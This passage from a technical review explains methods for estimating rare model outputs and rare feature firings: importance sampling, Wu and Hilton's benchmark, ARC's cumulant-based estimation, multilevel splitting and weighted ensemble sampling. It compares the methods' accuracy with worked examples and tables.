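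### Rare inputs

Asiaee's method changes the distribution of interventions but always draws inputs from $\mathcal D$. Suppose a circuit works on most prompts, but on one prompt in 100,000 it fails under every intervention, perhaps because a rare feature fires there. Each test then has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing the failure, whatever the proposal distribution for interventions, so finding it takes 100,000 tests on average.

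To reach such failures, the proposal has to cover inputs as well. If it draws an input $x$ and an intervention $i$ together with probability $Q(x,i)$, the weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\mathcal D(x)\,\Pi(i\mid x)}{Q(x,i)}.$$

The estimate remains unbiased if $Q$ covers every pair of input and intervention that can contribute to the average. Mixing the target and the proposal once, over whole pairs, is better than mixing inputs and interventions separately, because it gives a lower limit on the weights. With $a=0.5$, the weights are at most 2 with a single mixture and at most 4 with two separate mixtures. After no failures in $n$ tests, the upper limit on the failure rate would be $6/n$ with the single mixture and $12/n$ with the separate ones.

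The researcher also needs to know how likely each input is under $\mathcal D$ and under the proposal. This is easy for sentences built from templates. If a kiss is one of eight equally likely objects and the researcher uses it in half the tests, each test with a kiss has a weight of 0.25 and each other test has a weight of 1.75. It is also possible with a recorded corpus, where the researcher can separately sample the prompts on which the rare feature fires. The failure rate on those prompts alone may be more useful, and the researcher can estimate it without weights from a random sample of them.

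Newly written inputs are harder to weight, since nobody has a formula for the probability of a particular user message. A language model can assign probabilities to text, but the resulting claim is about text from that model. The weights can also vary so much that a few samples dominate the estimate, as with long texts in general. If $\mathcal D$ assigns an input zero probability, such as one containing a trigger that ordinary text never includes, a failure on that input doesn't change $\theta$.

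## Estimating the chance of a rare output over random inputs

Importance weights on inputs require a formula for each input's probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had such a formula because they built their inputs from random tokens with known frequencies. They estimated how often a small language model produces a particular rare output. Their benchmark concerns outputs rather than features, but the mathematics is similar. Researchers were still using it in 2026.

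Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment. They call the general problem *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over an exactly specified input distribution, when that probability is too small to estimate by plain sampling. Rare outputs matter because a deployed model may process far more inputs than its developers tested, and because a change in the inputs, such as a deliberate attack, can make a rare output common.

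### The benchmark

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and the top token is the one with the highest logit. Write $M_i(x)$ for the logit of token $i$ after input $x$. For a chosen target token $t$, the quantity to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[M_t(x) > M_i(x)\ \text{for all } i\neq t\right].$$

Wu and Hilton used transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight input distributions, each of which draws the token at every position independently. One produces English words at their usual frequencies, another does the same with Python code and always ends in a colon, and a third follows "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" with capital letters and punctuation. The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, and most of them are gibberish.

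To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The two larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens on the hexadecimal strings, so they used all of them. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so these estimates have a relative error of almost 50% for the rarest targets.

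Each method could make about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would produce an average of 0.66 hits for the most common targets and 0.00007 for the rarest.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate $x$ with $ax^c+b$, fitting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the true probabilities of the other targets. Someone working on a new problem wouldn't know the true probabilities and couldn't make this correction, so the published losses are probably lower than they would get from the raw estimates.

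### Tilting the tokens

The simpler of their two importance samplers, *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling*, keeps the positions independent but changes the token frequencies at each one. If token $v$ has probability $p_i(v)$ at position $i$, its new probability is

$$q_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right).$$

The score $s_i(v)$ is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to having $v$ at position $i$, a linear estimate of how much that token would raise the logit. The temperature $T$ controls how far the proposal moves from the target distribution. A lower temperature produces more hits but makes the weights more uneven.

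Suppose the target token ranks first only when three particular tokens appear at three particular positions, and each has a natural probability of 1%, so the event has a probability of one in a million. If each of these tokens has a score of 4, every other score is zero and $T$ is 1, tilting raises each token's probability to about 36%. The event then happens in about one sample in 22, and each hit has a weight of about 0.00002. With 65,536 samples, we would expect about 2,900 hits and a relative error of about 2%.

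The scores depend on the average gradient over inputs from the proposal, and the proposal depends on the scores, so Wu and Hilton update the two in turn. They draw 256 inputs from the original distribution, compute the gradients, tilt the frequencies, and draw 256 more inputs from the tilted distribution. They continue for 256 batches, using a moving average of the gradients. The estimate is the average of the weighted hits over all batches. The raw estimate is unbiased because each batch's proposal depends only on earlier batches, as with Asiaee's adaptive interventions.

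Tilting fails when the output depends on a combination of tokens. Wu and Hilton's example is a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, the last two match with probability 0.001. A tilt that gives one token half the probability at both positions makes matches common, but nearly all of them are matches of that token, which make up only a thousandth of the event's original probability. All other matches become four times rarer than under plain sampling. A proposal that copied the second-last token into the last position, which is impossible when tokens are sampled independently, would produce a match every time, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate would have zero variance.

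### A walk through input space

Their other sampler, *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling*, scores the whole input with the target's actual logit. Its proposal is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

Nobody can draw directly from this distribution, because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible input. Wu and Hilton instead use a random walk that visits inputs in proportion to $q$ in the long run. Each step works as follows:

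1. Choose a random position in the current input $x$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the target's logit at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token $v$ with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\exp(g_v/T)$, which gives a candidate input $x'$.
4. Move to $x'$ with probability $\min(1,r)$, and otherwise stay at $x$.

If $\phi(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$, then

$$r = \frac{q(x')\,\phi(x\mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x'\mid x)}.$$

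The unknown constant cancels in this ratio. The choice of replacement comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that break a model's safety training. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for bad inputs can become an importance sampler if one can compute the weights. But Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation* that an attacker needs only one kind of input that works, while an estimator has to cover all the kinds in a representative way.

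Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and recorded the next 2,048. An input's weight is proportional to $\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$, so the self-normalised estimate is

$$\tilde p = \frac{\sum_k e^{-M_t(x_k)/T}\,\mathbf 1[t\text{ is top}]}{\sum_k e^{-M_t(x_k)/T}}.$$

The walk also has to visit ordinary inputs, which have the largest weights. If it visits them too rarely, the denominator is too small and the estimate is too high.

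The temperature determines that balance. Suppose the target token's logit is 10 higher on inputs where it comes top than on all other inputs. If those inputs have a total probability of one in 10 million, a temperature of 0.62 makes the walk spend half its time on them, which is the best share for a self-normalised estimate. At the same temperature, the walk would spend 99% of its time on them if their probability were one in 100,000, and only 1% if it were one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used one temperature for all the targets in a distribution and tuned it on tokens more common than the test targets. They expect more careful tuning to improve both samplers moderately.

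### Recombining activations

Both samplers have to find inputs that produce the target token, and they return zero when such inputs are too hard to find, as when the output is a cryptographic hash of the input. Wu and Hilton's alternative, *quadratic logit decomposition*, needs no such input. It uses the model's final activation vector, which one matrix multiplication turns into the logits.

They record this vector for $n = 65{,}536$ ordinary random inputs. They then *whiten* the vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Each whitened vector splits into a part $a$ along a chosen direction and a part $b$ containing everything else. If the two parts are independent, the $a$ from one input can be combined with the $b$ from any other. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives $n^2$ artificial vectors, about 4.3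 billion, and the estimate is the fraction of them for which the target token ranks first.

Checking them all is quick. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that make the target win form a single interval, because winning means satisfying linear inequalities. After sorting the values, a computer can count those in the interval with two searches.

Suppose the target ranks first only if both parts take unusual values, each with a probability of one in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the probability that both are unusual is one in 100 million. The 65,536 inputs should include about 6.6 with an unusual $a$ and about 6.6 with an unusual $b$, but probably none with both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives about 43 hits among the 4.3 billion artificial vectors, which matches the true probability. The relative error is still about 57%, because those 43 hits come from only about 13 inputs.

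The advantage depends on how evenly the event is split between the parts. In Wu and Hilton's Gaussian examples, getting hits consistently takes about $p^{-1/2}$ samples when the split is even, or 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If $b$ matters twice as much as $a$, the number rises to $p^{-5/9}$, or 100,000. If only $a$ matters, recombination has no benefit and the number is a billion. Since $a$ has one dimension and $b$ has 511, Wu and Hilton look for an especially important direction for $a$, and choose that of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token.

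The method's weak point is its assumption that $a$ and $b$ are independent. Whitening removes correlation, but two uncorrelated quantities can still be extreme together. If an unusual $a$ makes an unusual $b$ ten times as likely in the example above, the true probability is one in 10 million and the estimate is ten times too low, however many samples the researcher takes. Wu and Hilton saw this kind of limit when they gave the method a much larger budget. It improved, but levelled off while still less accurate than the samplers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) rescored the benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero, and found that the method mainly overestimates rare events.

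### Which method won

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, followed by the typical error size as a multiple of the true value. These multiples come from Wu and Hilton's separate results for squared error in the logarithm. The "constant guess" uses the best single value for every target and stands for plain sampling. The "Gaussian fit" assumes that the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit has a normal distribution.

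| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49, 13-fold | 2.59, 14-fold | 2.62, 14-fold |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36, 11-fold | 2.50, 12-fold | 2.48, 12-fold |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70, 7.1-fold | 2.09, 9.2-fold | 2.16, 9.3-fold |
| Token tilting | 1.37, 4.4-fold | 1.70, 6.0-fold | 1.92, 7.5-fold |
| Random walk | 1.55, 6.1-fold | 1.65, 5.9-fold | 1.48, 5.3-fold |

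Tilting did better on the 1-layer model, the random walk did better on the 4-layer model, and the two were nearly level on the 2-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less linear and respond more to combinations of tokens, which tilting can't represent. The comparison slightly favours the walk because it used more model calls, about 98,000 including the discarded steps.

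Losses differ widely between input distributions, which the averages do not show. On the 4-layer model, the walk had a loss of 0.55 for inputs that pair letters with words, as in "A for American R for Return", while tilting had a loss of 2.30, little better than guessing. For Spanish tokens, tilting did better than the walk, with a loss of 1.66 compared with 2.19, and the decomposition also beat the walk with 1.77. A researcher with a new distribution could not be sure which sampler to trust. Running both would help, since a large disagreement between their estimates shows that at least one is wrong.

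Even the best average corresponds to a typical error of about fivefold, which is small enough for distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion but too large for measuring a probability to within 10%.

### From rare outputs to rare features

Whether the target token comes top depends only on the final activations, as Parulekar and Liu also note. A feature firing is a simpler event of the same kind. In an autoencoder with fixed thresholds, feature $j$ fires when its *pre-activation*, the value before the threshold is applied, is high enough:

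$$z_j(x) = w_j\cdot a(x) + b_j > \theta_j,$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation vector at the last token, $w_j$ and $b_j$ belong to the encoder, and $\theta_j$ is the threshold. Both samplers could use $z_j$ in place of the logit $M_t$. They need the pre-activation because the feature's output is zero wherever it is silent, so its gradient gives no direction to search in. The gradient also has to pass only through the layers before the feature, which makes each step cheaper for early layers.

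Nobody seems to have published a test of these samplers on features, so this use is an inference from the mathematics. If it works, it would provide an estimate of the firing rate and a collection of inputs that make the feature fire. The collection may be more useful, because its weights allow an estimate of an explanation's recall. Let $m(x)$ be 1 if the explanation covers input $x$ and 0 otherwise. Over the inputs from the walk on which the feature fires,

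$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{\sum_{k:\,\text{fires}} e^{-z_j(x_k)/T}\,m(x_k)}{\sum_{k:\,\text{fires}} e^{-z_j(x_k)/T}}.$$

Inputs on which the feature doesn't fire don't appear in this formula, so the walk no longer has to cover both the event and ordinary inputs. The weights are still needed because the walk visits strong firings far more often than they occur. At a temperature of 1, a firing 5 units stronger than another counts only 1/148 as much. Without the weights, the collection would have the same bias as a list of top activations.

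The walks could still miss a second meaning. Neighbouring inputs in a walk differ by at most one token, so the 65,536 recorded inputs contain far fewer independent examples. To get from one meaning to another, a walk may have to cross many inputs with low pre-activations, and it rarely moves to such inputs. If every walk stayed with the first meaning it found, and found each meaning with probability equal to its share of the firings, 32 walks would have a 19% chance of missing a meaning with a 5% share. In practice, more than the expected share of walks would probably find the meaning that is easiest to reach by changing one token at a time.

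Quadratic logit decomposition would not work for a single feature in its present form. A single feature has only one inequality, so the shortest whitened vector that makes it fire is perpendicular to the boundary. The part $a$ therefore determines the pre-activation, $b$ has no effect, and recombining the parts gives the same answer as plain sampling. For a top-token event, $b$ matters because it affects the logits of the rival tokens. A researcher could split the pre-activation evenly between $a$ and $b$ by choosing a direction at 45 degrees to the feature's whitened direction. However, there are infinitely many such directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the answer would be reliable only if $a$ and $b$ were independent in the tails.

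Compute also limits how many features the samplers can cover. They start again for each target, while plain sampling can record every token or feature in a single run. Using 65,536 model calls for each of 65,536 features takes 4.3 billion calls, as many as the plain sampling run that measured the true probabilities. For a dictionary of a million features, separate samplers would need about 15 times as many calls as that single run, which would measure the firing rate of every feature active on at least one input in 40 million to within about 10%. The samplers therefore make sense for a few features of special interest, or for features too rare for even a very large run to measure.

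### Inputs with known probabilities

Both samplers need to compute how likely an input is. Tilting multiplies the ratio $p_i/q_i$ over all positions, which is possible only because the positions are independent. The walk needs only the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$ for its acceptance rule, because $p(x)$ cancels from its weights. With independent tokens, that ratio depends only on the old and new tokens at the changed position.

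Ordinary text is harder. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the input distribution as the output of a separate generative model. If a walk then changes the fifth of 30 tokens, the probabilities of the 25 tokens after it also change, so each proposed step requires another run of that model. A recorded corpus would hardly work at all, because changing one word of a passage almost always produces a passage that isn't in the corpus. The new passage then has a probability of zero, so the walk would reject nearly every step. For a corpus, it is much simpler to scan the text and then take a stratified sample of the firings.

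Random tokens make the probabilities easy to compute, but the resulting claim is about random tokens, not real text. Suppose a feature fires on "don't stop", and each of the two words makes up one token in 1,000. If tokens are drawn independently, the phrase appears at a given position in one input in a million, but it might be fifty times as common in real text. Random tokens also change how often a feature's different meanings appear relative to each other. If a feature fires on a surname and on an unrelated three-word phrase, random tokens will produce the surname far more often than the phrase, even if the phrase is more common in real text. A recall estimate from such inputs could therefore be precise but wrong for real text. The collected inputs could still suggest meanings to look for in a corpus.

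### Estimation without samples

ARC has since concentrated on methods that don't run the model on sampled inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with an output that is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, which is too small to measure with any feasible sample. But someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. Quadratic logit decomposition assumes this kind of independence, whereas ARC wants to derive it from the network's structure.

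ARC conjectures that a method based on structure can always match the accuracy of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The method may need *advice*, a description of the relevant structure that is at most about as long as the network's weights. The conjecture isn't fully formal, because ARC hasn't exactly defined what counts as a method based on structure.

The most complete results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple layered networks, with Gaussian inputs. Its method uses *cumulants*, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are zero, so they measure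 how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

The calculation starts from the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly. An exact formula gives the cumulants after multiplication by a weight matrix. At each activation function, the method uses a polynomial approximation to calculate the new cumulants. It repeats these steps through the network to estimate the mean of the output. If the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, the mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$. For a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error, the method takes less computing time than plain sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

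To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a unit exceeds 3. This resembles a feature crossing its threshold more closely than a top-token event does. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, they compared the third-order method with 5,695 plain samples, which took about the same computation. At probabilities around one in 570,000, a hundredth of one in 5,695, the method's relative error was under 30%. Plain sampling would need about six million samples for the same accuracy. The method outperformed all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

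Depth weakens this advantage. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width, raised to the power $K$. In June 2026, ARC announced a public contest to find better methods for random networks. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, the third-order method's gain over sampling fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32 layers. The organisers then switched to networks with 16 layers of width 1,024, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive.

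Extending the method to trained networks is much harder. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian distribution, while training can make particular higher-order ones important. ARC hopes that advice updated during training could identify which to track, but it has no working method for this. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained. Estimating from structure remains difficult "even for tiny models", as ARC wrote when it announced the contest. Wu and colleagues also need inputs with a simple formula, and they list handling recorded data as an open problem.

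Low-order cumulants are not enough to estimate how often a rarely active feature fires. Suppose a feature's pre-activation follows a standard Gaussian distribution on ordinary tokens, but training has made it jump to about 10 on one token in 100,000. With a threshold of 5, the feature fires about once in 100,000 tokens. The jumps raise the variance by only 0.1% and give a third cumulant of about 0.01. An estimate from the first three cumulants gives a firing rate of about one in three million, which is 30 times too low because the jumps affect mainly the higher-order cumulants.

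## Reaching rare events in stages

The samplers in the previous section return zero if they never find an input that produces the rare output. Multilevel splitting instead moves a population of samples toward such inputs through a series of rising thresholds, each fairly easy to reach from the one before. It estimates the tiny probability as the product of the larger probabilities of getting from each threshold to the next. Physicists introduced the method in the 1950s to study particle transmission.

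### The algorithm

Splitting needs a score $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to the event, with the event itself being $s(x)\ge\tau$. For thresholds $-\infty=L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K=\tau$,

$$P(s(X)\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s(X)\ge L_k \mid s(X)\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

The usual version chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ samples from the target distribution and score them.
2. Set the next threshold at the score that the best tenth of the samples reach, or at $\tau$ if that is lower.
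3. Record the share of samples that reach the threshold, and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ samples again.
5. Perturb each copy many times with a random walk that preserves the target distribution, rejecting any move that takes the score below the threshold.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold is $\tau$, then multiply the recorded shares.

If the random walks work well, the final samples follow the target distribution restricted to the event. This distribution is the ideal proposal from the first section, so the samples need no weights. If the event were a feature firing, the share of these samples that match an explanation would estimate the explanation's recall.

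Suppose the event has a probability of one in a billion, split into nine levels that each have a conditional probability of one tenth, with 1,000 samples per level. In the ideal case, each level adds $(1-0.1)/(0.1\times1{,}000)=0.009$ to the relative variance, for a total of 0.081 and a relative error of about 28%. Plain sampling needs about 12 billion draws for the same accuracy. If each copy takes 1,000 perturbation steps, splitting requires scoring about 8 million inputs, which is still 1,500 times fewer than plain sampling.

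### Correlated copies and adaptive thresholds

The ideal case assumes that every copy moves far enough to become independent of the survivor it came from. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) shows that imperfect mixing adds terms to the variance. In the example, each survivor has about ten copies. If all ten stayed so close together that they passed or failed the next threshold as a group, the later levels would depend on 100 independent samples instead of 1,000, and the relative error would rise from 28% to about 85%.

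Correlation can also make the samples miss whole parts of the event. Suppose a feature has two meanings that are equally common among its firings, but the score rises late for one of them. Inputs leading to that meaning might make up only 0.1% of those above some early threshold, so a population of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none and the perturbations can't cross from one meaning to the other, the final estimate is half the true value and every final sample shows the same meaning. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) describes a run on a physics problem with two routes to the event, in which all 20 final samples descended from two of the original ones.

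Setting thresholds adaptively matters less. Cérou and Guyader prove that, as the number of samples grows, adaptive thresholds give the same precision as the best-placed fixed ones. With a finite number of samples, the estimate can be slightly biased because the same samples set the threshold and measure the share above it. In the example, counting the sample exactly at the threshold as a survivor makes the expected estimate about 8% too high. This bias shrinks like $1/N$, and leaving that sample out of the count removes it in the ideal case.

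The choice of score matters much more. The best score is the probability that the event will happen from the current state, which physicists call the *committor*. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) found that this score kept the variance near its theoretical minimum. A simpler score raised the variance and left an apparent bias that persisted as the number of samples grew.

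### Image classifiers

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used splitting to estimate how often a small random change to an image makes a neural network classifier give the wrong answer. Their score was the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right class. This difference rises gradually as the classifier becomes less certain.

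The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting, with 10,000 samples per level and 1,000 steps per copy, found violations of all 172 in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328 properties.

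On image classifiers, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever the event was common enough to check. Larger images needed more perturbation steps. Webb and colleagues kept a tenth of the samples at each level because keeping more, which in theory reduces the variance, introduced a bias in practice.

The algorithm also needs a stopping rule, because if the event is impossible, the thresholds approach $\tau$ forever. It stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was about $10^{-109}$ in one experiment. A zero is weaker evidence than this number suggests, because the running estimate covers only the regions that the score led the samples into. The algorithm could miss an isolated region of violations with a far higher probability.

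### Splitting in activation space

Text can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so Parulekar and Liu perturbed activations instead. They applied splitting to the model's final activation vector on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where the event is that a target token gets the highest logit. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event happens when the score reaches zero.

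The random walk needs a probability for every activation vector, including those that no recorded input has produced. Parulekar and Liu whiten 65,536 recorded activations and assume that each of the 512 whitened coordinates independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. They call this distribution the prior. Its tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's. A coordinate exceeds 10 with probability about one in 12,000, compared with less than one in $10^{23}$ for a standard Gaussian.

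If $\pi$ is the prior, each step proposes

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla\log\pi(u)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. The gradient comes from the prior and has nothing to do with the target token. It pulls each coordinate $u_j$ towards the centre with strength $6u_j/(5+u_j^2)$, which keeps the samples near typical activations, while the rising thresholds push them towards the event. The method rejects any proposal below the current threshold and applies the usual Metropolis–Hastings correction to the rest.

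Parulekar and Liu used 2,000 samples and 900 steps per level. On the 2-layer model, an estimate for one token took 408 seconds. Quadratic logit decomposition, which recombines parts of recorded activations, took 1.3 seconds, and the two token-space importance samplers took 72 and 132 seconds.

### How to score an estimate of zero

Whether splitting was more accurate depends on the scoring method. Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment in Wu and Hilton's scoring because it relies on known answers, so they score the raw estimates. Token-space importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite.

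Parulekar and Liu's alternative stays finite and needs the true probabilities only for grading. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, the loss is

$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ limits the loss when $p$ is zero, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for underestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$, an estimate 1,000 times too low and one 1,000 times too high both have a loss of about 59. At $\alpha=2$, which is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from $\varepsilon$, the loss is 992 for the underestimate and 5.9 for the overestimate. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions.

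| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tilting | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Random walk over tokens | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Activation-space splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

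With equal penalties, splitting has the lowest loss on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly ties with the decomposition on the 2-layer model. With the heavier penalty for underestimates, the decomposition has the lowest loss on all three, because it tends to overestimate. The same reversal occurs without the new loss, since splitting does better under squared error in the logarithm, an older, symmetric measure, while the decomposition does better under the ordinary Itakura–Saito loss.

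The near-tie between splitting and the decomposition on the 2-layer model comes from one input distribution, hexadecimal strings, where splitting had a loss of 273. On the other seven distributions, its loss averaged 19, compared with 52 for the decomposition. Splitting also did better on all three models for targets rarer than about one in 2 million. For more common targets, the decomposition did better on the two larger models.

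The token samplers' scores are a poor measure of the size of their errors, because the scores depend heavily on $\varepsilon$. At $\alpha=1.5$, returning zero gives a loss of about 30 for a target with a probability of one in a billion and about 3,400 for one with a probability of one in 100,000. When Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, the samplers' losses changed a lot, but at $\alpha=1.5$ the comparison between splitting and the decomposition did not.

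Every target has a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so a constant guess of one in 10 million is never wrong by more than a factor of 100. At $\alpha=1.5$, its loss is at most 16.2 on any target, which is lower than the average loss of every method in the table. Choosing this guess requires knowing the range of probabilities, and a few enormous errors make up most of the methods' average losses. Even so, the comparison supports Parulekar and Liu's objection, because the adjustment in the 2024 benchmark must have hidden many large errors.

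The adjustment still has some use because it removes a consistent bias, so the adjusted loss tests whether a method can tell rarer targets from more common ones. If the bias stays the same for rarer events, a researcher could fit a similar adjustment on events common enough to measure directly. The unadjusted loss is the better guide for someone who has to use a single raw estimate.

### Two biases in activation space

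Repeating a run would not reveal these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times on the same tokens, the estimates typically varied by about 25% or less. Across tokens, the spread of the errors ranged from about 5-fold to over 1,000-fold, depending on the model and input distribution.

One cause is a prior that doesn't match real activations. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 tokens on the 2-layer model with hexadecimal inputs. With a Gaussian prior, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With heavier-tailed priors, the number fell to six at ten degrees of freedom, one at the default of five, and zero at three. Assuming that coordinates are independent can also make estimates too low. If two coordinates each exceed 10 once in 12,000 inputs, independence implies that both do so about once in 140 million, but it happens much more often if the same inputs push both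 up. Replacing the default prior with one whose coordinates share a heavy tail also reduced the number of these underestimates to zero, although that is a difference of only one token.

Poor mixing seems a less likely cause. Within a level, the score stopped depending on its earlier values after about 9 to 13 steps, far fewer than the 900 available. This check can't rule out that the walks stay stuck in separate regions, because the score could look well mixed within each one.

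The other bias comes from activations that no input produces. A model with a finite vocabulary and a fixed input length can produce only finitely many activation vectors, but the prior gives probability to the whole space around them. Splitting may reach the event at points that no text produces, and those points still count towards the estimate. A better-fitting smooth prior would reduce the first bias but could not remove this one.

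Both biases would matter for features. The feature at the end of the previous section fires when its pre-activation exceeds 5. Its pre-activation is Gaussian on ordinary tokens but jumps to about 10 on one token in 100,000. A sample of 65,536 activations has a 52% chance of containing none of these jumps. If it contains none, a standard Gaussian prior for the pre-activation would give a firing rate 35 times too low, while Parulekar and Liu's Student-t distribution would give one about 200 times too high. Most of the firings predicted by the Student-t prior would also be only slightly above 5, while the feature's real firings are at about 10.

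Activation-space splitting also produces vectors instead of texts. Nobody can read a vector and judge whether it matches an explanation, so the method could estimate a firing rate but not recall or precision.

### Reallocating effort among partial outputs

With a language model, a simpler way to make copies diverge is to let the model continue writing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) uses this to estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful completion. The randomness comes from the model's own sampling.

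The method starts many completions with equal weights. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the partial texts into bins by how likely they seem to lead to the event, and gives each occupied bin about the same number of copies. The copies in a bin share its total weight equally. The unmodified model then continues all of them, and the estimate is the total weight of the finished texts in which the event happens.

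Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial texts are in a promising bin and 990 are in an ordinary one. Each bin receives 500 copies. Each promising copy now has a weight of 0.00002, down from 0.001, and each ordinary copy has a weight of 0.00198. If one in 1,000 promising texts leads to the event and no ordinary text does, the expected number of hits rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The average estimate is one in 100,000 with or without the copying. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, so a bad choice affects only the variance.

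It can make the variance much worse. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model, using a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 completions. They compared several ways of forming the bins, each with 40 runs of 14,336 samples. The last column gives the variance of plain sampling divided by the method's variance.

| How the method formed bins | Mean estimate and spread between runs, per 100,000 | Runs that returned zero | Gain over plain sampling |
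|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state, then toxicity score | 1.29 ± 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Hidden state of the latest token, then toxicity score | 1.19 ± 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 ± 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 ± 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |

Using the toxicity score throughout made 97% of the final samples toxic, but it estimated the probability of a toxic story less accurately than plain sampling. Early in a story, the score measures how toxic the text already is, which is a poor predictor of how toxic the finished story will be. Liu and colleagues therefore grouped the early partial texts by the model's hidden states and switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. Even with the best version, the spread of the estimates was larger than the probability being estimated. The reference probability is also uncertain because it comes from about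 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so differences of a few percent between the mean estimates have little significance.

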